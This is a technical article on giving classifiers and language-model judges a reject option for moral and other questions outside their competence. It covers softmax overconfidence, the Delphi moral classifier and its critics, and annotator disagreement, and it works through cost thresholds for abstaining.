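# Abstaining versus Forced Choice: Reject Options for Classifiers Asked Moral and Other Questions Outside Their Competence

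## Why a forced-choice classifier cannot say it does not know

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that label a tumour "malignant" or "benign" from its measurements. Most classifiers are forced-choice, meaning that they return one of the listed answers for every input. Some also have a reject option, which lets them abstain, or give no answer, when they lack a sufficient basis for one. The difference matters more now that people put moral and other disputed questions to software, sometimes to classifiers built for the purpose and often to language models used as judges or advisers.

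A model might screen actions proposed by an automated office assistant, such as refunding an overcharged customer or reading a colleague's private mail, and return "acceptable" or "wrong" for each. Its makers train it on a few thousand descriptions of actions, each labelled with the verdict people gave it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match as many of the labels as possible. The model then classifies actions nobody has labelled.

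Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, describes a conventional classifier as answering a question from a fixed set of answers, and an abstention as a response from outside that set. The screener's set contains only "acceptable" and "wrong", so it will return one of them even when given "alphabetise the tide". Schuster's own example is a dog-breed classifier that names a breed when given a picture of a cat, even though the right answer is not in its set. The design relies on what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption, that inputs in use will come from the same source as the training data, though in practice a classifier can receive any kind of input.

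One might still hope that the model's confidence would give the problem away. Often it does not, and the arithmetic shows why.

### What softmax throws away

Inside the screener each verdict receives a score, a plain number with no fixed range. (Machine-learning papers call these scores logits.) A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose the refund scores 2 for "acceptable" and −1 for "wrong":

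- acceptable: e² / (e² + e⁻¹) = 7.389 / 7.757 = 0.953
- wrong: e⁻¹ / (e² + e⁻¹) = 0.368 / 7.757 = 0.047

The screener returns the verdict with the larger number, and many systems then report the 0.953 as a confidence score.

Now suppose "alphabetise the tide" scores −8 and −11, so neither verdict has much support. The powers of e are tiny, about 0.000335 and 0.000017, but dividing each by their sum again gives probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047. Only the gap between the scores matters, because adding the same constant to both multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. If the scores stand for evidence, softmax keeps the difference in support between the verdicts but discards the total amount of evidence.

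*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language models. Scores of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 30 and 28. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model trained on a question three times, with three different answers, can give the same probabilities as a model trained on it 3,000 times, with answers that fall into the same three groups.

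The discarded total can carry information. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles received one familiar picture and one picture of a house number. Softmax gave top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but a summary of the raw scores before softmax was 11.19 for the familiar picture and 7.11 for the house number. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly fix the overall level of the scores. Ma and colleagues argue that training constrains the level in practice, which makes a low total a useful clue to ignorance but not a calibrated measure of it.

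The program must return a verdict even when the scores favor neither one. Scores of 1 and 1 give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and software commonly breaks such a tie by picking whichever verdict comes first on the list. Exact ties are rare. At 0.501 against 0.499, the screener returns "acceptable", and unless somebody kept the probabilities, the record looks the same as the one for the refund.

### Far from the training data

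The strange input happened to receive a gap of 3, but for a large family of neural networks, inputs far enough from the training data will almost always produce a large gap. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs that result. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. While the same units stay on, the network only multiplies and adds, so each verdict's score is a straight-line function of the input. The slopes change when the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off. A finite network has finitely many on-off patterns, so these boundaries divide the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions.

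If the screener reads each action as a list of numbers (people affected, money at stake, hours of work lost), then multiplying every number by a steadily growing factor traces a straight ray outward. The regions are convex, meaning a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region never returns. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one, and from then on each score follows a single straight line. Unless two lines happen to have the same slope, the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit.

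If the gap is 3 at some point on that last stretch, ignoring the constant terms, the leading verdict has a probability of 0.953. Twice as far out, the gap is 6 and the probability is 0.9975. Ten times as far out, the gap is 30 and the probability is within about one part in ten trillion of 1. The probability rises even though nothing about the action has become clearer. If the training data held only decisions affecting a few hundred people, a policy affecting a hundred million may receive a near-certain verdict just because its numbers are large.

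The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or "leaky" ReLU units (which let a small fraction of a negative sum through), and with average or maximum pooling. It requires the mild condition that no two verdicts have identical slopes in a region, and it holds for almost every direction. Dividing all the scores by a constant before softmax is a common way to reduce confidence, but the effect still occurs farther out. A reject option that relies on a threshold on the softmax probability will not catch such inputs.

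The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an input cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images, but when the researchers forced the values back into the allowed range, the ordinarily trained networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the inputs. The overconfidence was milder on unscaled inputs. The CIFAR-10 network averaged a top probability of 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.95 on its own test images.

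Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, an older design in which each score depends on distance to stored training examples, approach equal probabilities as inputs move away from those examples. A screener of that kind would give probabilities near 0.5 and 0.5 on the hundred-million-person policy, but under forced choice it would still return a verdict.

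### Are large modern models still overconfident?

The theorem does not cover many current networks. Language models, for instance, contain normalisation steps that rescale the numbers inside the network to a standard size, so they are not made of straight-line pieces. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, but small real networks behaved the same way in the paper's experiments. A bounded output can still give high confidence. If the gap between two classes' scores can never exceed 6, confidence can still reach 0.9975. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) makes the general point that a network's uncertainty is not guaranteed to rise when inputs leave the training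 distribution.

Measurements of how well classifiers' confidence matches their accuracy are mixed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image models with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On familiar photographs, the newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. As the researchers added blur, fog and other damage, confidence and accuracy moved closer together in the newer models, while the older ones went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. This is a real improvement, but it has two limits. After the team retrained the models on medical images, calibration again got worse as errors rose. The damaged photographs also still showed things on the list of answers, which makes them a much easier test than giving the dog-breed classifier a picture of a cat.

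Recent studies of language models mostly examine stated confidence, a percentage that the model writes out, which is not the same as a softmax probability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its ranking was still informative, since a solved problem had received a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The overconfidence may be partly a selection effect, because the model chose the problems and was more likely to include those whose chances it overestimated.

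On more ordinary questions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is smaller, and it varies widely between developers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly everything and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of unfamiliar questions. Its 200 multiple-choice items include 50 that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. On these 50, the best-calibrated of the 15 models tested tended to state 25% confidence, the correct figure for a blind guess among four options, and if anything were underconfident. But over the whole test, five of the 15 did worse than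 a guesser who always states 25%. Overconfidence is therefore still common in large models but no longer universal, so a developer has to check for it in the specific model and kind of question.

### Three states behind one number

Even a well-behaved probability leaves out some information. The screener may return "acceptable" when it has learned the answer, when it has plenty of evidence pointing both ways, or when it has no relevant evidence. The scores below are invented, and higher totals represent more evidence.

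| State | Scores (acceptable, wrong) | Probabilities | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 12, 9 | 0.953, 0.047 | acceptable |
| Even balance of evidence | 10.1, 10.0 | 0.525, 0.475 | acceptable |
| No relevant evidence, small gap | −8.0, −8.1 | 0.525, 0.475 | acceptable |
| No relevant evidence, large gap | −8, −11 | 0.953, 0.047 | acceptable |

A forced-choice classifier can return 0.525 for a hard case or a meaningless one. It can also return 0.953 because it knows the answer or by an accident of extrapolation, so neither score shows whether the question is within its competence.

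A language model chooses among words, and several may be right. When Ma and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 for the name of a president, the leading candidate, "Barack", got a probability of only 0.377 because many other names would also have been correct. When they asked about the future of the universe, on which the model had apparently learned only one hypothesis, it produced a high probability. A middling probability can therefore come from a known answer, as well as from an input unlike the training data or a question whose options are evenly balanced. The last two call for different treatment because one is an outlier and the other is ambiguous, though a system may have reason to abstain on each.

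### How a prompt or a parser forces the choice

Unlike a forced-choice classifier, a language model can write anything, including "I can't judge this without knowing whether she agreed". Whether anyone sees that sentence depends on the software around the model.

The simplest constraint is the prompt. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, shows the model two states of the world and ends with the instruction "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'", a format it calls forced choice. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the same wording, along with a version that lets the model reason at length before it writes "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". The parser, the code that reads the reply, then extracts the letter and discards any doubt the model expressed in its reasoning.

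Other software ignores the written reply and records whichever answer letter ("A", "B" and so on) the model gives the highest probability as its first token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this method's results with what models actually wrote. For the small chat model Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on as many as 66% of opinion questions. On a set of test questions about moral scenarios, the model declined to answer every question in its text, but the first-token method still recorded letters. Those replies were refusals produced by safety training, not abstentions for lack of evidence, but the method would have missed abstentions too.

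Constrained decoding goes further and stops the model from writing anything but the permitted answers. At each step the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest, as *Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes. The rule in *Data-Balanced Curriculum Learning for Audio Question Answering* (2025) allows free reasoning but then only A, B, C or D as the answer. Suppose the screener is a language model that would begin "I can't tell" with probability 0.90, "A" with 0.06 and "B" with 0.03. If the software masks everything except the two letters, the probability of A becomes 0.06 / 0.09, or 0.67. The result no longer shows that the model had put 0.90 on "I can't tell", much as softmax discards the total evidence. *Constrained Decoding* argues that the technique generally improves answers by moving probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. That is plausible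 when the right answer is on the list, but otherwise the "invalid" output may have been the best one.

Sometimes the scoring method forces a choice even when the model doesn't make one. When a model refuses or gives an unreadable reply, *ConfidenceBench* enters a randomly selected answer at 25% confidence. This is defensible, because dropping those items would make models that decline the hard ones look better than they are, but it also means the data contain answers that no model gave.

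How much a forced choice distorts the answer depends on the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it appeared to rank nationalities, but with a neutral midpoint added, it consistently valued them equally. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values, and they gave one of those two answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice between A and B hides both "Equal Preference", which is a substantive claim that the options tie, and "Depends", the only one of the two that comes close to an abstention.

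The loss also occurs when language models grade the output of other systems. A grader limited to "Yes" and "No" must pick one even when both are reasonable, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that ranked best under the usual forced-choice checks performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for items with more than one reasonable rating.

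However, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Skip" or "Prefer not to answer" to several tests of social bias and found that the models' preferences rarely moved by more than five percentage points. Models used the extra option, but the answers they did give showed much the same pattern as under forced choice.

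## Deciding which questions should get no verdict

Before adding a reject option, a developer should write down what an abstention will mean. Annotators need the definition to know when to use the new label, and testers need it to tell a good abstention from a bad one. "Abstain when unsure" is too vague for either job. The screener might be unsure about reading a colleague's private mail because the description leaves out whether she agreed, because nothing in its training data resembled the case, or because people disagree about privacy at work. Asking the colleague would supply the missing fact but wouldn't settle the disagreement about privacy.

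Delphi, a moral classifier from 2021, shows what can happen when nobody makes these distinctions.

### Delphi had an answer for everything

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained Delphi, a language model, to predict people's moral judgements of everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries to its public demo. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes the training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, mostly from educated white Americans, which the team assembled from existing datasets.

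The journal paper reports that Delphi's answers matched held-out labels 92.8% of the time. Its methods section describes a slightly looser test, in which three crowdworkers voted on whether each of 1,000 sampled answers was plausible. On the same kind of test, GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with worked examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. These models are several generations old, so the figures don't show how well current models would do. The test items also came from the same sources as the training data, and "no verdict" was not the right answer to any of them.

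Outside the test, people could type in anything. Delphi called "throwing a ball" okay, "throwing a metal ball" dangerous and "throwing a meat ball" rude. The team fairly offers these as evidence that the model responds to small changes in context, but they also show that it had no way to decline to judge a silly question. The paper's showcase of predictions includes a judgement on mowing the lawn when there is no grass. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi statements from psychological questionnaires. It agreed with "I am proud of my country's history", which describes the feelings of whoever typed it.

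For a described action, Delphi returned one of three classes (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Jiang and colleagues define the discretionary class as a neutral class for decisions that are up to the individual, such as which shirt to wear to work. Calling that choice discretionary answers the question, so the class is a neutral verdict rather than an abstention for uncertain cases.

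The scoring fits this reading. To compute a two-way accuracy, the team merged "discretionary" with "positive", because the line between the two is often unclear. The merger is reasonable if "discretionary" means "permitted". If it meant "I don't know", the merger would count ignorance as approval, and a model that answered "discretionary" to everything would be marked correct on every good action in the test. Fraser and colleagues instead gave the class half a point, midway between agreeing and disagreeing with a questionnaire item, which also assumes the model has taken a position.

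Little in the training data could have taught Delphi when to abstain. One source, the ETHICS dataset, contributed 21,000 situations that the Delphi team describes as unambiguous, each with one of two labels. Leaving out hard cases makes the labels more reliable, which is sensible for testing basic moral knowledge, but it also removes the examples that a reject option would need most. ETHICS supplied only about 1% of the Norm Bank, so this filter can't explain much by itself, but the larger sources had no label for abstention either.

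The Delphi team later collected data that could have supported an option to give no verdict. They had five annotators judge each of a set of difficult queries from the demo, then separated the queries on which all five agreed from those on which they split. They still scored models on both groups against the majority's verdict, arguing that accuracy shows which model best reflects average human judgement. They also had annotators correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 public queries and retrained the model on the result. This replaced bad verdicts with better ones but did not change the list of possible answers.

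### What the critics said, and the replies

Talat, Blix and colleagues responded to Delphi within months in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) and developed the argument in a peer-reviewed paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022).

For a designer, the most useful point Talat and colleagues make is that Delphi's data contain many non-moral judgements. Delphi said "it's bad" of drinking soy milk if you have a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. It said "you shouldn't" about both Mormons and pregnant women drinking coffee, though the first reason is religious and the second medical. The word "should" is also ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what you want, what would serve your goals or what the rules require, and Talat and colleagues regard only the last as an ethical question.

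Jiang and colleagues answer in the journal version that they deliberately included a wide range of judgements, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That is a decent defence of including table manners, but it doesn't cover questions about allergies, which involve neither morals nor conventions. The soy-milk query still appears among the paper's representative predictions. If a screener trained on such data labelled an action "wrong", nobody would know whether the label meant cruel, rude or unhealthy.

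The critics also object to averaging. They argue that a model like Delphi can at best reproduce the results of a poll of its annotators, yet its outputs, such as "it's wrong", are prescriptive. Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes its participants' judgements without endorsing them, and that it "certainly is not ready" to guide anyone's daily decisions. But the outputs never included that qualification. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, points out that an accurate descriptive output would read more like "these annotators think doing homework is good".

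A system that predicts opinion can handle a split without abstaining, because "about 60% would call this acceptable" is a complete answer. A system that labels actions acceptable or unacceptable can't give that answer. The written definition should therefore start by stating which of these the classifier does. The screener labels actions, because somebody will act on its verdict.

Delphi did poorly even as a predictor of divided opinion. In *Apolitical Intelligence?*, Rystrøm (2023) took social issues from ISideWith, a website that matches American voters to parties, turned each question into a statement, and had another model write variations in case the wording mattered. Rystrøm then compared how spread out Delphi's probabilities were with how evenly the site's users had divided, and found no relationship. Delphi's predictions were confident for most statements, whether the public nearly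 all agreed or was evenly divided.

Delphi's answers were also closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. The gap between its answers and those of Democrats was about 11 percentage points smaller than the gap between its answers and those of all users, while for Republicans it was about 14 points larger. The site's users are probably not typical Americans, so some of the lean could come from them, as Rystrøm acknowledges. The sample is less likely to explain why Delphi's uncertainty was not linked to disagreement among users. Without that link, a threshold on Delphi's confidence would not have picked out the contested questions.

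Talat and colleagues think moral verdicts from a machine shut down the debate through which societies work out their ethics, and they call such systems unsafe at any accuracy. On that view, the screener should abstain on every moral question or not exist. Jiang and colleagues point to evidence from law, anthropology and psychology of wide moral agreement. For a tool that checks office tasks, their position seems stronger. Hardly anyone needs a debate about whether to invent a debt and bill a customer for it, and a screener that abstained there would only pass the question to people who all agree. The critics' argument is much stronger where people disagree, which is a reason to choose carefully which questions get a verdict.

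### Abstentions, neutral verdicts and refusals

Delphi's middle class is easy to mistake for an abstention, and so is a refusal. The screener and the assistant it serves might produce any of these responses:

- **Verdict:** "Reading her private mail against her wishes is wrong."
- **Neutral verdict:** "Which of the two meeting rooms you book is morally indifferent."
- **Abstention:** "I can't judge this without knowing whether she agreed."
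- **Refusal:** "I won't help you guess her password."

One way to tell the abstention, the refusal and the neutral verdict apart is to ask what would change each one. Learning that the colleague agreed could turn the abstention into "acceptable". Removing the refusal takes a change of rule, since the system may already have the password, or be able to find it, and declines because of what would follow. The neutral verdict, like any other verdict, changes only if it was mistaken.

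The system should record each type of abstention under its own code. Otherwise a developer could think the small chat model declined every moral scenario because it had unusually low confidence in its moral answers, when it had only learned to avoid the subject.

### Reasons to abstain

Schuster divides abstentions by cause. In outlier abstention, the input is too unlike the training data for any answer to look likely. In ambiguity abstention, the input fits more than one answer, as with a dog that has a retriever's build and a Labrador's coat.

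The right answer for an outlier may not be on the classifier's list, as with the cat in the dog-breed example. A classifier trained only on summer photographs may also get a husky in the snow wrong, even though "husky" is on its list, and the developer can fix that by adding winter photographs. Ambiguity is usually harder to fix. If two breeds overlap in the features available to the classifier, more photographs of the same kind will only show the overlap more clearly, though a new kind of measurement might separate them.

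These two causes cover most of what can go wrong when a classifier labels a picture of a dog. Moral questions add at least four more causes, because they are descriptions that somebody wrote about matters on which people hold views. The examples in the table assume a screener trained on ordinary office tasks.

| Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Reorder a hospital's waiting list for kidneys | Pass it to someone who knows the field; consider adding such cases to the training data |
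| Ambiguous question | Tell a nervous new colleague that her poor presentation went well | Set out what counts for and against |
| Missing information | Read a colleague's mailbox while she is away | Ask whether she agreed |
| False premise | Apologise to customers for last week's data leak, when there was no leak | Point out the error and ask for a corrected description |
| Not a moral question | Use the blue template for the quarterly report | Say so, and leave it to whoever decides on templates |
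| Contested question | Give the office charity fund to a campaign for free birth control | Describe the disagreement and leave the decision to a person with the authority to make it |

Missing information is probably the most common of these in practice, because short descriptions leave so much out. Fitzgerald tested a classifier trained on Moral Stories, a dataset of short narratives about right and wrong actions. It was 99.8% accurate on the original test. Fitzgerald then edited descriptions from the dataset so that the right label flipped, often by changing only three to five words, and accuracy fell to as low as 51%, about chance. This was a small student project in which one person wrote the edits and decided the new labels, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But it shows that a classifier can score almost perfectly on a test and still miss details that change the right verdict.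 If a description leaves out such a detail, even a perfect reader would have to ask for it before giving a verdict.

False premises are harder to catch. A classifier given only the words "apologise for last week's data leak" cannot determine whether the leak happened without access to the company's records or a user who will confirm the facts. Delphi could sometimes reject a false claim entered as a statement, answering "women cannot be scientists" with "no, women can". None of its three classes for actions allowed this, so it had to accept the description of an action as given.

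Ambiguous and contested questions are easy to confuse because both produce divided votes. When a question is ambiguous, the same person can feel torn. Most people who consider the poor presentation can see the case for both honesty and kindness, and may hesitate between them. People may be quite certain of their answers to a contested question but disagree with each other. A list of pros and cons helps someone who is hesitating, but it is less useful to two people who have already heard all the arguments and still disagree.

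More than one reason can apply to the same case, so the definition should also say in what order to check them. It makes sense to check first whether the description is true and complete, because correcting it may remove the difficulty. The next checks are whether the question is a moral one and then whether the training data covered anything like it. The last is whether the remaining doubt reflects a close call or a lasting disagreement. A developer who starts with the last check will label many questions "contested" that were only badly described.

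### Turning annotators' votes into labels

Suppose ten people label each action for the screener. If the form offers only "acceptable" and "wrong", they face the same forced choice as the classifier, and their doubts will not be recorded. A better form also offers "morally indifferent", "not a moral question" and "can't tell", with a line for the reason.

The formula Rystrøm used to measure how divided people are, which comes from earlier research on controversy, is a convenient way to sort the results. It calls the quantity contention. With two options, contention is 4 times the share of people choosing one option times the share choosing the other. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 at an even split. With *k* options the general form is

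contention = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − the sum of the squared shares).

Here are three invented items. The calculation counts only the options that somebody chose.

| Action | Votes | Contention | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer that a parcel has shipped when it has not | 9 wrong, 1 acceptable | 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 | Wrong |
| Read an absent colleague's mailbox to find a contract | 6 acceptable, 4 wrong | 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96 | Abstain; find out why |
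| Order oat milk instead of dairy for the office kitchen | 5 not a moral question, 3 acceptable, 2 wrong | 1.5 × (1 − 0.38) = 0.93 | Abstain; may not be a moral question |

With a 9–1 split, the parcel gets the label "wrong". The one dissenter may have misread the question or clicked the wrong button, and requiring unanimity would mean abstaining on many easy cases. The dissenter's reason is still worth reading, in case it mentions something the others missed.

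Ten votes are a small sample, though. If 60% of the wider population thought an action wrong, a panel of ten would still produce nine or ten votes for "wrong" about 5% of the time, so around 46 of every 1,000 such questions would look settled. The reverse error is rarer. If 90% of the population thought the action wrong, six or fewer of the ten would say so only about 1% of the time. Extra votes are therefore most useful on lopsided results where a mistaken verdict would do real damage. How lopsided a vote must be to justify a verdict depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, which the annotators' votes don't measure.

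When ten people vote 6–4 that reading a colleague's mailbox is acceptable, the developer should read their reasons before choosing a label. Taking the majority's answer would teach the screener that reading the mailbox is acceptable and discard the four objections, but labeling the item "contested" would be premature. The six may have assumed that the colleague had given permission, and the four that she had not. If so, the developer can write one version with permission and one without, then collect new votes on both. If the version with permission comes back 10–0 for "acceptable" and the version without it 9–1 for "wrong", the original split came mostly from the missing detail. Both fuller versions become ordinary training items, and the original gets the label "abstain: missing information".

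If annotators still disagree once they all have the same facts, the developer has to find out whether the question is ambiguous or contested. Asking each annotator how close the decision felt would help. A 6–4 split suggests an ambiguous question if all ten found the decision close, and a contested one if all ten were sure of their answers.

**Half say it is not a moral question.** In the oat milk example, the result depends on how we count the five votes for "not a moral question". Dropping them gives 3–2 for "acceptable", a verdict resting on three people out of ten. Counting them as approval, much as Delphi's two-way scoring counted "discretionary" as positive, gives 8–2. Both results leave out the fact that half the annotators rejected the question. The label should be an abstention with that reason attached. If nine of the ten had rejected the question, the screener could learn to reply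 that the choice of milk is not a moral matter. With only five, it can't give that reply with confidence, since some people do think that buying dairy is wrong.

The mailbox and oat milk items have almost the same contention, 0.96 and 0.93, but they need different responses. The formula can find items that need a second look, but the annotators have to provide the reason for the contention.

Some questions that need an abstention will not show up in the votes at all. As Schuster notes, finding an ambiguous input requires the labels, but finding an outlier requires only the inputs. Ten people could agree unanimously that selling places on the kidney waiting list is wrong, and it would still be an outlier for a model that has only seen office tasks. The developer has to find such cases by comparing them with the training data, or write some deliberately and label them "abstain" by hand. (Whether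 the screener then learns abstention as one more answer or has a separate check attached is a matter of construction, which comes later.)

A unanimous vote also depends on who was asked, since contention varies between populations. Rystrøm's example is gun control, which divides Americans but is barely debated in Denmark. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean. Ten American annotators might well have all agreed with Delphi, giving a contention score of zero. So the definition of the screener's competence should state whose judgements it rests on, and the panel should include people like those the verdicts will affect.

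### Does disagreement mean there is no right answer?

Someone might object that a divided vote proves little. People once disagreed about slavery, and one side was right. If moral questions can have right answers that many people fail to see, a 6–4 split seems a poor reason for a well-informed system to abstain.

The objection is right that disagreement does not prove a question has no answer. Talat and colleagues describe a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses differed, but the ox still had a weight, and the average guess came close to it. They contrast this with moral questions, which in their view have no single answer that anyone can verify in that way. But an answer may exist even if nobody can verify it. They also condemn discrimination against Roma people while noting that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. That condemnation is hard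 to reconcile with the idea that moral questions have no answers a majority could get wrong.

A developer who wants a program to estimate the weight of oxen can train it on readings from a scale instead of people's guesses. But when a moral question still divides people who have the same facts and have heard each other's arguments, there is no way to check answers that both sides accept. The developer therefore can't measure how often the screener is right, and the question falls outside its competence, whether or not a right answer exists. Someone who is sure which side is right can also accept this reason for abstaining, because they may know the answer even though nobody has shown that the screener gets it right.

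A more troubling worry is that this lets any large minority block a verdict. Suppose four annotators in ten thought it acceptable to reject job applicants for being Roma. A screener that called the matter contested and described both sides would do harm. The remedy is to settle some answers by rule before counting votes. The Delphi team did this when testing their model for bias. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, assumed that every group had every right, and counted any disagreement from the model as an error. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, and the retrained version failed on 0.7%.

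The screener's developer could treat employment law and company policy in the same way. But every answer fixed by rule brings somebody's values back in, and Jiang and colleagues had built Delphi from many people's judgements partly to keep their own values out. A short list of such rules, with a named person responsible for each, is better than making the same choices unnoticed in the labelling instructions. Both the rules and the unanimous verdicts need periodic review because, as John Stuart Mill remarked in a passage Talat and colleagues quote, what everyone believes in one age can seem absurd in a later one.

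When the screener abstains on a contested question, its message to the user could state that informed people disagree about this kind of action and that there is no agreed answer to check the screener's output against. "There is no right answer" would be a mistake, because that is a controversial position in moral philosophy, and the screener has no more basis for it than for "acceptable" or "wrong".

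## Weighing a wrong verdict against an abstention

Even with a written definition of abstention, a developer has to decide how much doubt should rule out a verdict. That depends on how bad a wrong verdict is compared with an abstention, which leaves somebody to review the question or do without an answer.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to make this comparison is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a correct verdict costs 0 and an abstention costs *c*. If a verdict has probability *p* of being right, the expected cost of giving it is

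*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p*.

The most probable verdict therefore has the lowest expected loss of any verdict, 1 − *p*, where *p* is its probability. Abstaining has a loss of *c* whatever the right answer is. The system should answer when *p* is at least 1 − *c* and otherwise abstain.

If a wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss *c* of 0.2, the threshold for answering is a 0.8 probability of being correct. A verdict with a probability of 0.85 has an expected loss of 0.15, so the system should give it. At 0.70 the expected loss is 0.30, so it should abstain. Over 100 questions at 0.70, answering would produce about 30 errors and a total loss of about 30, compared with 20 for abstaining. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, give the example of a program that diagnoses an illness when it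 is at least 80% confident and otherwise recommends more tests.

The system can follow the rule without an exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision when the threshold is 0.8. An error in the confidence score changes the decision only when it moves the score across the threshold.

With two verdicts, abstaining is never worthwhile if its loss is more than 0.5. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the more probable verdict has a probability of at least 0.5 and an expected loss of at most 0.5. With more verdicts the limit is higher, because the largest probability can be smaller. Ramaswamy and colleagues put it at (*n* − 1)/*n* for *n* verdicts, or 0.75 for four.

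### When one mistake is worse than the other

The screener's two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose the loss is 10 for passing a harmful action, 1 for blocking a harmless one and 0.5 for abstaining. If *q* is the chance that the action is harmful, the expected losses are 10*q* for passing it, 1 − *q* for blocking it and 0.5 for abstaining.

Passing has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 10*q* is less than 0.5, which means the chance of harm is below 5%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 1 − *q* is less than 0.5, which means the chance of harm is above 50%. The screener should abstain between those points.

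| Chance of harm | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Pass |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Abstain |
| 70% | 7.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Block |

In terms of confidence scores, "acceptable" needs a score of at least 0.95, but "wrong" needs only 0.50.

Without a reject option, the screener would have to switch from passing to blocking at a single probability of harm. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, calculate such a threshold for a student who may drop out, where unnecessary support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000. Offering support has the lower expected cost once the chance of dropping out exceeds 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The screener's costs have the same ten-to-one ratio, so under forced choice it should block any action with more than a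 9.1% chance of harm. Most of the actions it blocked at a 20% chance of harm would therefore be harmless. A reject option is useful here mainly because it sends those actions to a person.

Changing one cost at a time shows what moves each edge of the abstaining zone:

| Change | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% |
| Abstaining costs 0.2 | 2% | 80% |
| Abstaining costs 0.8 | 8% | 20% |
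| Passing a harmful action costs 100 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Blocking a harmless action costs 2 | 5% | 75% |

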